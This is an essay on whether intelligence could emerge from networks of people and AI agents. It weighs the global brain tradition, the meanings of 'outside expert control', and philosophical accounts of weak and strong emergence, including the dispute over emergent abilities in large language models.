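# Emergent intelligence in distributed human-machine systems, and what a claim of emergence must show

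## The idea of an intelligence spread across people and machines

A distributed human-machine system consists of many people, programs and AI agents whose joint behaviour arises from their exchanges, without central control. Examples include the web and its users, and a stock market in which software places many of the orders. Some writers hold that intelligence well above the human level could appear in such a system before it appears in a machine that experts built for the purpose. They usually say that it would "emerge", a word with two senses. In the weak sense, the behaviour follows from the parts, but in practice people find it only by watching or simulating them. In the strong sense, it does not follow from the parts even in principle.

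### Where the idea came from

The best-known early statement of this idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research center. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Interfaces might tie people to computers so closely that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

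The parenthesis in the second route makes people part of the thing that wakes up. Vinge put networks and interfaces together under "intelligence amplification", which he thought would be easier to achieve than pure AI because it starts from minds that already work. His example was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity if the people who ran them had not had the Usenet "group mind" to consult. This group mind was fairly modest, consisting of system administrators who answered each other's questions. But he also judged that the internet was advancing faster than any other project on his list and might bring on the singularity first. He thought most developers of such technology did not recognize what they were working on, and remarked that even an internet that wakes up together with all mankind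 could be seen as a nightmare. In his later talk notes, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) was more hopeful about this path because it might let something like humanity guide what came next.

The idea of society as a thinking whole is much older than the internet. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen traces it through the nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer, who compared society to an organism but thought the comparison failed for consciousness, which is concentrated in one small part of an animal but spread through all the members of a society. In the 1930s, Paul Otlet and H. G. Wells imagined a worldwide store of knowledge that anyone could consult. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin went further and foresaw a layer of thought around the earth, the noosphere, in which minds would join in a kind of super-consciousness.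 In 1982, the British physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" for a simpler version of Teilhard's idea.

Russell argues mostly by analogy. In his chapter *Towards a Global Brain*, people are the nerve cells and telecommunications the nervous system. An embryo's brain first multiplies its cells and then connects them, and humanity seems to Russell to be passing from the first phase to the second as population growth slows and communication spreads. He adds that the planet has very roughly as many human minds as a brain has nerve cells. Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, restate this as a threshold argument, claiming that several times in evolution a new level of organization appeared once a system had about 10 billion units. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy. The brain is usually estimated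 to have nearer 100 billion neurons, so the numbers do not match, and even a match would not explain how or why the units should organize themselves. He suspects, plausibly, that this branch of the tradition is wishful thinking.

Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, had a more exact idea, the "metasystem transition", which he and Cliff Joslyn define in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*. A metasystem transition occurs when some number of copies of a system S, possibly with variations, are joined into a new system S′ that also has a mechanism controlling how the copies behave and how S′ produces them. S′ is then a metasystem. If A is the highest activity of S, the new activity A′ is the control of A. Single cells becoming a multicellular organism is the classic case, and conscripts becoming an army is another.

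Talk of a global brain often leaves out the control mechanism, although the definition depends on it. The mechanism need not be an organ or a commander. According to Turchin and Joslyn, in the earliest multicellular life it was whatever physical process held the cells together. But anyone who thinks that the internet is turning people into parts of a higher system still needs to explain what governs the parts. Heylighen tried to do so. He and Johan Bollen designed algorithms that strengthen a link between two web pages when users visit them in succession, much as a synapse strengthens when two neurons fire one after the other. He also took seriously the main obstacle, free riders, who profit from a group's effort and contribute nothing. Evolution has rarely produced new levels of organization because cooperating parts need protection from exploitation, and Heylighen concluded that humanity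 is not yet a superorganism. He hoped that shared culture, spread by communication technology, would pressure free riders to cooperate. He is much more optimistic in his abstract in *The Global Brain*, where he predicts that the network will eventually show a "pragmatic version" of omniscience and omnibenevolence, and describes the scenario as "fundamentally optimistic".

In 1996 Heylighen and the mathematician Ben Goertzel founded a group to work on these questions. Goertzel's *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about that time, distinguishes a web full of intelligent programs, each serving its own ends, from a "global Web mind". Such a mind arises when the programs form a self-organizing pattern, with memory and thought-like structure that nobody programmed into any one of them. Goertzel turned to the web because no single computer of the day had enough power for human-level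 intelligence, while all the connected ones together did. That reason has weakened considerably, since companies later built data centers large enough to train very capable models in one place. He also warned, in a point that has held up better, that an arbitrary population of intelligent agents is no more likely to form a mind than randomly wired brain tissue is to form a working cortex.

In *Childhood's End*, the historian of science George Dyson (2019) treated the idea as already realized. He argued that a search engine began as a model of human knowledge and has become human knowledge, and that a successful social network no longer models people's relationships because people now have those relationships on it. "No one is at the controls," he wrote, and the army of programmers whom the public imagines in control is an illusion. But later in the essay he says that the companies that control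 the flow of information "rule a growing sector of the world". Both statements can be true only if "control" has two meanings.

The most direct recent restatement is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026). They think the picture of a single, enormous machine mind is almost certainly wrong. They expect instead that eight billion people will interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city". They cite Vinge for the picture they reject, which is a little unfair given the second item on his list.

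### Agents, models and AGI in late 2026

A base model is the trained AI model that an agent runs on. It is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Many agents can share one base model, so a thousand agents may be a thousand copies of the same model with different instructions.

An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools and sometimes other agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts a scheme from Bommarito and colleagues in which an agent needs at least a goal, some perception of its surroundings and the ability to act on them. A full agentic system also repeats the cycle of perceiving and acting, and adapts to feedback. In *Holos*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) build each agent from a language model, a prompt that gives it a role, a set of tools and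 a memory of past interactions. Agents of this kind now do ordinary computer work with some reliability. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

Several agents together form a multi-agent system. Nie and colleagues rank these systems by size and looseness, from fixed teams with a set workflow, through networks of more than a thousand agents that route tasks as they go, to "ecological societies" of over a million agents whose connections keep changing. They place their own platform, Holos, at the top. Its population figures need some care, because most of the agents are stored in a database as short descriptions until they are needed for a task. Evans and colleagues point to two looser cases, OpenClaw and Moltbook. OpenClaw is open-source software for running agents that persist on a computer, and Moltbook is a popular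 social network whose members are agents. They call these "embryonic glimpses", which seems about right.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means a system able to do any task that people routinely do. Usage varies a lot. The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates generality from level of ability: a pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate. After the release of Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no test has general acceptance. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra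 scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If Brockman and Huang are right, a company reached AGI with a single model, and the network idea has to be about something beyond it. The society adds a caution that applies to networks too. Within days of those statements OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account a more capable internal model generated the proof and Astra then served to formalize and verify it, but abilities that several systems show between them do not automatically belong to any one of them. (General ability in a network of agents, none of which is general alone, goes by the name "patchwork AGI".)

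### Four claims in one

People who say that a network of humans and machines is becoming an intelligence may mean any of four things:

- The capability claim: the network can do more than its members can.
- The unity claim: it works as one system, so that a description of the whole captures something that a list of the members would miss.
- The goal claim: it has aims of its own, which can differ from those of the people in it.
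- The control claim: nobody controls it.

Dyson's best example is the live traffic map. Phones on the road send their position and speed to the company that runs the map. Its software works out which roads are slow and suggests routes, and the drivers who follow the suggestions change which roads are slow.

The capability claim holds, at least for knowledge. No driver could track the speed of traffic on every street in a city, but the drivers and the map together do. They may not get everyone home sooner, since a map can send too many cars down the same side street. The unity claim holds in part. The drivers are coupled, because each one's choice affects the advice the next one gets. But they have separate destinations, and if half of them stayed home, the rest would carry on much as before. The goal claim fails. Drivers want to arrive and the company wants to keep its users, but we can explain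 a jam without supposing that the traffic has a goal of its own.

The question of control makes the example awkward for Dyson. He writes that if enough drivers use the map, there is "no central model except the traffic itself". Nobody decides where each car goes or where the next jam will form, but the company wrote the routing rule and can rewrite it, the city can close a street, and any driver can ignore the phone. Several parties can change the pattern, though none dictates it. This also resolves the apparent contradiction in Dyson's essay, because a gatekeeper can rule a system by setting its terms while nobody steers it from moment to moment.

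Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* has the same double usage. It opens by saying that no person, organization or computer controls the global brain, and later reassures readers that all the people who are part of it control it. These statements are consistent if the first denies a single controller and the second asserts joint influence. The FAQ compares this control to a market, where demand governs supply. The comparison is fair but not entirely reassuring, because everyone in a market influences prices but no single trader can stop a crash. The FAQ allows for this and suggests that a regulating body may sometimes have to change the network's standards.

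Other cases combine the claims differently. An army, for example, has unity and a definite controller. In *Emergences*, the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019) thinks that corporations, his favourite example, already have "emergent goals" that don't match those of their founders, shareholders, employees or customers. In the discussion that followed, the psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that people became healthier and safer as such organizations grew, and that nothing in principle forces their goals to conflict with ours. Her reply is about whether the goals are harmful, and leaves open whether corporations have them. According to the global brain FAQ, by contrast with Hillis, the network's goals will simply be humanity's. So people who agree that a collective is highly capable can still disagree about whether it has goals of its own.

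None of the four claims settles whether a network is conscious. Vinge's phrase "wake up" obscures this because it suggests both that a network becomes very capable and that it begins to experience something. Hillis thinks that corporations have power and goals but are probably not conscious. A network could be capable, unified, purposeful and beyond anyone's control without experiencing anything, and a conscious network might be weak and easy to switch off.

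### What "outside expert control" can mean

The control claim is often more specifically that such an intelligence would arise outside the control of experts. This too has several readings. One is that no developer planned the system as a whole. Vinge had this in mind when he took the anarchy of the internet's growth as evidence of its potential, and so did Goertzel when he described a pattern that nobody programmed into any part. Holos doesn't fit this reading, however freely its agents interact, because a team designed its five layers, task dispatcher and internal economy.

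Another reading is that no overseer notices what the system has become. Hillis thinks this is likely, because people expect artificial intelligence to look like a single humanlike machine and so have "a lot of trouble perceiving" anything else.

The last and most serious reading is that no overseer can redirect the system. Hillis argues for this from Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics. As he states it, a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. He concludes that no individual controls Google, because no individual has as many states as Google. The argument works against complete control but is much weaker against redirection, because a controller who wants only to stop a system, or to hold one quantity below a limit, does not have to match it state for state. For example, a regulator can break up a company without understanding everything that happens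 inside it.

A system can be outside expert control on one of these readings and within it on another. Nobody designed the English language and no academy could redirect it very far, but every linguist recognizes it. Nobody planned Wikipedia's millions of articles as a whole, but its administrators can lock a page in seconds. Conversely, a company might design every detail of a network of agents, fail to notice what the agents were doing together, and still be able to shut them all off once told.

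## Weak and strong emergence, and the charge that the word explains nothing

If intelligence emerges from a network of people and machines, it depends on them and would disappear if they did. It must also be somehow independent of them, or it would not need a separate name. The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, takes this dependence and independence as the two hallmarks of anything emergent, and admits that together they look inconsistent at worst and like getting something from nothing at best. Strong and weak emergence are two ways of reconciling them.

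### Strong emergence

The classic definition of strong emergence comes from the British philosopher C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*. Suppose that every whole made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R has certain characteristic properties. Those properties are emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of A, B and C on their own, or in wholes of other kinds. Broad thought that emergent properties still occur regularly. Silver and chlorine, combined in the right way, always give something with the properties of silver chloride. But as far as anyone knew in 1925, a chemist could learn those properties only by studying silver chloride. A clock's behaviour is not emergent, because someone who had never seen a clock could work it out from the design and the general laws of mechanics.

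Chemistry soon stopped being a good example, since quantum mechanics explained how atoms bond. Broad's definition is also awkward because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* notes, it uses a test of what someone could know to identify something he thinks is true of the world itself.

The usual modern definition of strong emergence comes from David Chalmers's *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). A high-level phenomenon is strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths at the lower level. *Strong and weak emergence* (Chalmers 2006) adds that the phenomenon must arise from the lower level. Chalmers's definition is harder to satisfy than Broad's condition because it lets the deduction use every lower-level fact, including how the parts behave inside the whole, whereas Broad lets it use only how they behave outside it.

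Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not deduce what it is like to see red. If so, physics needs extra fundamental laws that link physical states to experiences. Bedau calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". When he looked for evidence that science had any use for it, he found philosophers citing the same few papers by Polanyi and Sperry, most of them then about 25 years old.

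### Weak emergence, tested on a glider

Bedau defines weak emergence for a system with many small parts and a rule, the microdynamic, for how the state of each part changes. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule to all the parts step by step. The external conditions are the starting state, whatever enters from outside and any chance events. No formula lets anyone skip ahead, and even an imaginary calculator, however fast, would have to go through all the steps.

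His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and each with eight neighbours. At every step all the cells change together under one rule:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

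The glider is a pattern of five live cells. Here it is over four steps, with live cells marked #:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 4 the original shape reappears one cell down and one to the right. On an otherwise empty grid it will travel along that diagonal forever, although no cell moves and the rule includes nothing about motion.

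The glider is not strongly emergent, because everything about it follows from the rule and the starting cells, as Chalmers says of such patterns. It also fails Broad's test, because one could learn how a cell responds to its neighbours from patterns without gliders, and then work out the glider on paper.

Whether a glider in the Game of Life is weakly emergent depends on the definition. For Chalmers, a phenomenon is weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the lower-level principles. The glider qualifies, at least for someone who has not seen one before. Although the glider is the stock example of emergence, a lone glider does not really qualify under Bedau's definition, the best-known one, because its path can be predicted without simulating every step. Four steps of simulation show that the pattern repeats, and arithmetic then shows that it will move 250,000 cells along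 the diagonal in a million steps.

The appearance of gliders from a random start does pass the test. If someone scatters live cells at random, in general the only way to find out whether they will soon produce a glider is to run the rule. The R pentomino, another pattern of five cells, spreads outward and throws off gliders. It settles down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells, and nobody knew a way to get those numbers except by letting it run. Conway also proved that streams of gliders can carry signals between patterns that act as logic gates, so the grid can contain a universal computer. It follows that no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle.

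Behavior that is unpredictable in this sense can still follow statistical laws. Bedau points out that anyone who runs enough random grids can measure how often gliders appear and state the result as such a law. The behavior can also be managed. A pattern called an "eater" destroys any glider that hits it, and someone can put one in place without knowing when the next glider will come.

According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Epstein describes Bedau's definition as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the small scale and the large, and Wilson objects that a notion based on what one can derive is about knowledge, whatever Bedau intends. Bedau replies to this sort of complaint that a shortcut either exists or does not, whether or not anyone has found it. That seems right, but it means that anyone who calls a particular network weakly emergent in the strict sense is claiming that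 no shortcut exists, and outside mathematics almost nobody can show that. Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, allows for a range of notions, including one for properties that have a shortcut in principle but that people must simulate in practice. This looser notion is the sensible one to use for networks of people and AI agents.

### Kim's argument against higher-level causes

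People often say that a market punishes firms or that a network shapes its users. This is downward causation, the influence of a whole on its own parts, and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought it fatal to strong emergence. In the words of Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, it is emergentism's "raison d'être" and may also be what undermines it. Laid out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. **Dependence.** The lower-level state fixes the emergent property, so that two systems alike in every lower-level respect also share their emergent properties.
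2. **Irreducibility.** The emergent property is nevertheless something more than that lower-level state.
3. **Efficacy.** It makes things happen, including among the parts.
4. **Closure.** Every lower-level event that has a cause has a sufficient lower-level cause.
5. **Exclusion.** An event with one sufficient cause does not, as a rule, have a second and independent one.

By closure, any lower-level event that the emergent property supposedly causes already has a sufficient cause among the parts. By exclusion, the emergent property is then redundant. It could make a difference only if the parts would have behaved differently under their own laws alone, but then the whole would have overridden those laws and closure would be false. The five premises therefore cannot all be true.

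It is hard to avoid this problem by denying that emergent properties depend on what they emerge from. Kim uses pain as an example. If a brain state came with pain one day and without it the next, nobody would have reason to say that pain emerged from that state.

Bedau gives up irreducibility, and for weak emergence I can see nothing wrong with that.

A wave that flattens a sandcastle also moves each grain of sand in it, and nobody thinks of the wave and its water molecules as competing causes, because the wave consists of what the molecules do. Bedau makes the same point with a glider gun, a pattern in the Game of Life that fires a glider every 46 steps. A cell in the gliders' path is repeatedly alive for four steps and then dead for 42. The gun causes this rhythm, but only through the game's ordinary rule, applied cell by cell. The causation is also not circular, because the whole affects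 its parts at later moments and never changes the conditions from which it arose.

Kim could accept most of this. He thinks a property reduces to the lower level once someone defines it by its causes and effects and finds the physical state that plays that role. He would not call such a property emergent, so his disagreement with Bedau is largely about the word "emergent". Intelligence, in the sense of an ability to solve problems, looks like a good candidate for this kind of definition, whether or not pain is one too.

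Chalmers is willing to question closure. He sees nothing incoherent in laws that apply only when parts form certain large configurations. But he knows of no compelling example outside consciousness, and thinks measurement in quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find one.

Another reply concerns explanation. Suppose that a transit strike puts so many cars on the road that everyone in an office arrives late. An account of how each car blocked the next would be true, but it would leave out that different cars would have produced the same jam, because traffic had passed a critical density. Bedau concludes that the large-scale explanation has its own autonomy. This shows why higher-level explanations are worth having even if all causation happens at lower levels, though it does not refute Kim, whose argument is about causes.

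Bedau does not claim this for every weakly emergent pattern. A messy patch of live cells might happen to emit six evenly spaced gliders, as a glider gun would. Altering a few cells in the patch would probably stop the stream, whereas many different guns produce the same stream. Only the gun, then, supports a general claim about what would happen if the details were different. An impressive result from a network of agents may likewise be a regularity or a fluke.

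### Five types of emergence

Words like "unexpected" depend on who is looking, and Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, try to do without them. They compare two theories of the same system. The detailed theory has states *a* and a rule E₁ that turns each state into the next. The higher-level theory has states *b* and its own rule E₂. A map Φ assigns a summary state to each detailed state. The higher-level theory emerges from the detailed one when

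Φ(E₁(*a*)) = E₂(Φ(*a*)).

In words, running the details forward and then summarizing gives the same result as summarizing first and running the summary forward. The match may be approximate and may hold only under certain conditions, but this is still a demanding requirement, because throwing away information usually ruins prediction. The earth's orbit can be predicted from the position and momentum of its centre of mass and those of the other bodies in the solar system. An arbitrary selection of facts about the earth's atoms would be useless for this.

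Carroll and Parola then sort cases by how the summary relates to the parts:

| Type | How the higher level relates to the lower | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless (0) | The lower level need not divide into parts | Classical motion from a quantum wave function |
| Direct (1a) | Each higher-level thing consists of a local group of parts, and a short formula gives its state | The density and pressure of a fluid, from its molecules |
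| Incompressible (1b) | The groups are local, but the map is hardly shorter than a list of cases | A glider in the Game of Life |
| Nonlocal (2) | Higher-level things depend on parts scattered through the system, or interact in ways that look nonlocal from below | A treaty in international relations |
| Augmented (3) | Some higher-level variables are not fixed by the parts at all | Consciousness, on Chalmers's view |

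The first four types are weak emergence, and the augmented type is close to strong emergence. "Local" here refers to which parts interact noticeably, and physical distance may not matter. One example Carroll and Parola give is a network of people on the internet, who may deal closely with someone on another continent and never with the person next door.

They call the glider incompressible because no description of what it is would be much shorter than a list of its cells. Bedau asks instead whether there is a shortcut to predicting what it will do, and for a lone glider there is. A thing can therefore be easy to predict even when it is awkward to define. A market index is the opposite case, since its formula is simple but its movements are hard to predict.

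### Which type a distributed intelligence would be

A distributed human-machine system has obvious parts, so the featureless type is not a natural fit. Some facts about the system are direct or nearly so, such as the average of a team's estimates. But the features that tempt people to speak of a single intelligence are mostly nonlocal. A price, a shared plan or a body of knowledge that thousands of people and programs keep correcting depends on members all over the network. Engineering can make such a feature local, as when a small team of agents keeps its plan in one file that a coordinator edits.

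The augmented type would require that two networks could have the same people, programs and machines, all in the same states and exchanging the same messages, and yet differ in which problems they solved. People can expect intelligence to emerge from a network without believing this. The capability claim is about what the network can do, and what it does consists of what its members and machines do. The unity claim requires a description of the whole that predicts well, as specified by the equation above (the next section uses such descriptions as a test). A network could have a goal of its own if it kept returning to some outcome after disturbances, even when no member wanted that outcome, and this too could follow entirely from the members' exchanges. The control claim is about who can change the system, which strong emergence would not settle.

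Consciousness does not change this. Chalmers argues that someone who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could in principle deduce all the others, including those of economics. On his view, the consciousness of each person in a network is strongly emergent, but their joint behaviour is not a further case of strong emergence. Whether the network itself has experiences is a separate question.

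Carroll and Parola do suggest that augmented emergence might be more natural where the parts are themselves complex, as cells and people are. A theory of individuals might work well for a few at a time but omit something that matters only in large groups. This is a serious practical worry for anyone who tests AI agents individually and then releases thousands of them. But if the theory failed in this way, the obvious conclusion would be that it was an incomplete theory of the individual agent, and the remedy would be to study agents in larger groups.

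That remedy is available only because the emergence is weak. If a network's abilities follow from its members and their exchanges, researchers can build small versions, change one thing at a time and learn something about the large ones. The results may not hold at a larger scale, which is an ordinary scientific difficulty.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Setting strong emergence aside leaves the question of what the word "emergence" adds. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, thinks it usually adds nothing. He argues that the common definition, a phenomenon that arises from the interaction of many lower-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent is about as informative as saying it is not a quark.

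Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people offer the word "emergence" as an explanation. Someone who learns that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon can make no new predictions, but they may feel that the question has been answered and stop asking. Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether the meaning changes. He accepts "emerges from" when a specific model follows, such as physicists' model of how chemistry arises from interactions between atoms.

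Much writing about the global brain fails this test. If "the internet will become intelligent" and "intelligence will emerge from the internet" lead to the same expectations, the second is just a grander way of saying the first. The threshold argument of Mayer-Kress and Barczys is poor, but it does a little better on this test because it specifies how large a network has to be before something should happen.

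The simplest defence of the word "emergence" is that it carries some information. DragonGod, in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares it to "recursive". Knowing that quicksort, a method for sorting lists, is recursive is not enough to write it, but it narrows the search. Similarly, someone who calls consciousness an emergent property of the brain predicts that single neurons are not conscious. A commenter called gjm replied that this defines an emergent property as one that a whole has and its parts lack, so weighing more than a kilogram is as much an emergent property of a brain as being able to appreciate Mozart. Some scholars accept such consequences. Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, counts the function of any ordinary machine as the simplest type of emergence. But if the word applies to every ordinary machine, we learn little about a network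 by calling its behaviour emergent.

A better defence is that the word marks a level of description. A traffic jam or a market is emergent in Carroll and Parola's sense if one can ignore nearly all its details and still predict what it will do. This is a substantial claim, since it is false for most ways of summarizing a system. It also answers the charge that everything is emergent, because even if everything above the quarks has some good higher-level description, a particular description can still be wrong. Someone who claims that a social network behaves as a unit has to say which summary of the network predicts its behaviour, and that summary then provides the explanation.

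Writers also use the word to rule things out. Broad set his theory of emergence against the idea of a special component, such as the "entelechy" that some biologists of his day thought was present in living bodies and absent from dead ones. Others use the word to deny that anyone designed or directs the pattern. Both denials are useful when people are inclined to look for a master program or a hidden planner. But they leave almost everything else about a system open, since a clock also lacks a special component and no one designed the weather.

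Bedau gives the most exact defence of the word, which is that it names a computational limit. Huneman (2008) agrees in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, arguing that definitions in terms of wholes and parts let in too many ordinary properties, while the lack of any shortcut through a simulation is an objective fact that does not depend on our cognitive abilities. Calling a system emergent then means that anyone who wants to know what it will do must run it or watch it. This is a claim about prediction and does not explain how the system does anything.

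Each of these defences succeeds on its own, but they defend different meanings of "emergence". Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that everyone who told him the word had a useful meaning gave a different one. He is right that the word cannot replace a model, and none of the replies rebuts that, but he goes too far if he means that it can never inform anyone.

So a claim of emergence has to name the parts, how they interact and the higher-level regularity that results. The interaction is the easiest to leave out. Broad gives the example of two taps that each fill a tank at a known rate. Together they may not fill it at the sum of those rates, because they may share a pipe, and then each runs more slowly when the other is open. Similarly, knowing what each of a thousand AI agents can do alone is not enough to predict what they will do together, even if they are copies of one model.

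Bedau describes a computer model by Norman Packard that meets all three demands. The parts are simple simulated creatures that look for food on a grid. They interact by eating the same food and getting in each other's way, and those that eat enough have offspring. Each creature passes on genes for how it behaves and, in one version, a gene for how often those genes mutate. A population that mutates too little gets stuck in its habits, and one that mutates too much loses its good ones. The predicted regularity is that mutation rates will settle between these extremes, and they did, at roughly one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Without selection, the rates drifted at random. At step 333,333 of one run, the experimenters scrambled every creature's behavioural genes, so the population had to rediscover good habits and had none to preserve. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell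 back once the population had recovered.

Nobody set those rates, and Bedau calls the pattern weakly emergent because only simulation reveals it. But the explanation is the balance between keeping old habits and finding new ones, and the scrambling could have shown that explanation to be wrong. One could similarly claim that, because drivers follow the live traffic map's advice, the side streets next to a closed main road should clog faster as more drivers use the map. This claim may be false in a given city, but it can be checked, and it doesn't need the word "emergent".

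## Emergent ability and emergent intelligence

People who build language models use "emergence" more loosely than philosophers do. They call an ability emergent if small models lack it, large ones have it, and nobody predicted it. When a growing network of people and AI agents does something new, neither the surprise nor the suddenness supports the conclusion that a new kind of intelligence has appeared, though observers may reach it by the same reasoning. The debate over language models shows why.

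### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues started the argument in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They plotted models' accuracy on many tests against scale, meaning the amount of training or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On many tasks, accuracy stayed close to the level expected from guessing through several sizes and then rose sharply. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) highlight three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

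A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that for some of these abilities the jump came from the scoring. An arithmetic test, for example, usually gives credit only for a completely correct answer. When they used a score that gave partial credit, the improvement was gradual.

Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵, and a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

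| Chance that each digit is right | Five-digit answer right | Ten-digit answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% |

Between the last two rows, the model improves by only 15 points on single digits, but its score on five-digit answers rises by more than 40. All-or-nothing scoring also hides early progress. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time does much better than guessing, but it gets only about one five-digit answer in 400 right, so it would probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

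The addition results bend in the same way. If the sums had three digits and the errors were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to single-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The last gap is still large, but the biggest model had 13 times as many parameters as the middle one, which had only about twice as many as the smallest. Per doubling in size, single-digit accuracy actually rose more slowly in the second stretch than in the first. (This is a rough check, since one missed carry can spoil two digits.)

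The ability is still real, and its usefulness does jump, because a mostly right sum is of little use to anyone who needs a correct one. But that jump is no longer a reason to think that something changed abruptly inside the model.

The dispute is not settled. Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies question how far the finding of smooth progress extends, and Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, conclude that continuous scores remove some jumps and leave others. Although all-or-nothing scoring can create jumps, averaging over training runs can hide others. When researchers train the same model many times from different random starting points, the runs can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. If the share of runs with the ability rises gradually from 10% to 90% as models grow, the average score also rises gradually,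 even though hardly any single run has an intermediate score.

Berti and colleagues think researchers have been arguing about the wrong thing, because an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. That seems right. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, a half-written program may do nothing until someone adds the final loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would say that anything had emerged. Conversely, pressure and density give a good higher-level description of a fluid without any jump.

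Surprise is an even worse guide to emergence, because it depends on what the observer already knew. Few people know what is in a language model's training text. Someone who learned that it contained thousands of worked sums would find the model's arithmetic less surprising, even though the model had not changed.

### What Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell ask for

Their minimum requirement is a coarse-graining, a summary of a system's details that still predicts what it does, much as Carroll and Parola's equation demands. For a language model, the details are its parameters and the activity that passes through them, so someone who claims emergence has to identify a simpler set of variables inside the model that explains the behaviour in question. Krakauer and colleagues add that the word typically applies when at least some of five conditions also hold:

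- **Scaling:** adding more components of the same kind produces a new organization that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly at some value of a control variable, as water does when it freezes, and needs a new description afterwards.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed representations and uses them to do better.
- **Novel bases:** it finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build up a large number of cases.
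- **Generalization:** what it acquires on one task helps it with different ones.

"At least some" is vague, and most of the rigour comes from the coarse-graining. OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, shows what coarse-graining involves. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside the model. If the model uses that representation, the state of the 64 squares and whose turn it is can replace the full history of the game, and two openings that lead to the same position should produce the same predictions. That would be a real coarse-graining, even though no jump in ability with model size was involved. But another study described the inside of the model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues left the case open because they considered the evidence weak that the board representation caused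 the model's predictions.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Krakauer and colleagues call emergence "knowledge-out" when a property comes from many simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, although no one selected its atoms for this. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the structure comes from complicated surroundings or inputs that have shaped the parts. Their examples include flocks of birds, brains and economies. Language models clearly belong in this category as well.

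The crystal's large-scale property is remarkable in itself because nothing put it there. Training, however, adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit an enormous body of human writing, so good results alone can't show whether an ability emerged or was put in piece by piece.

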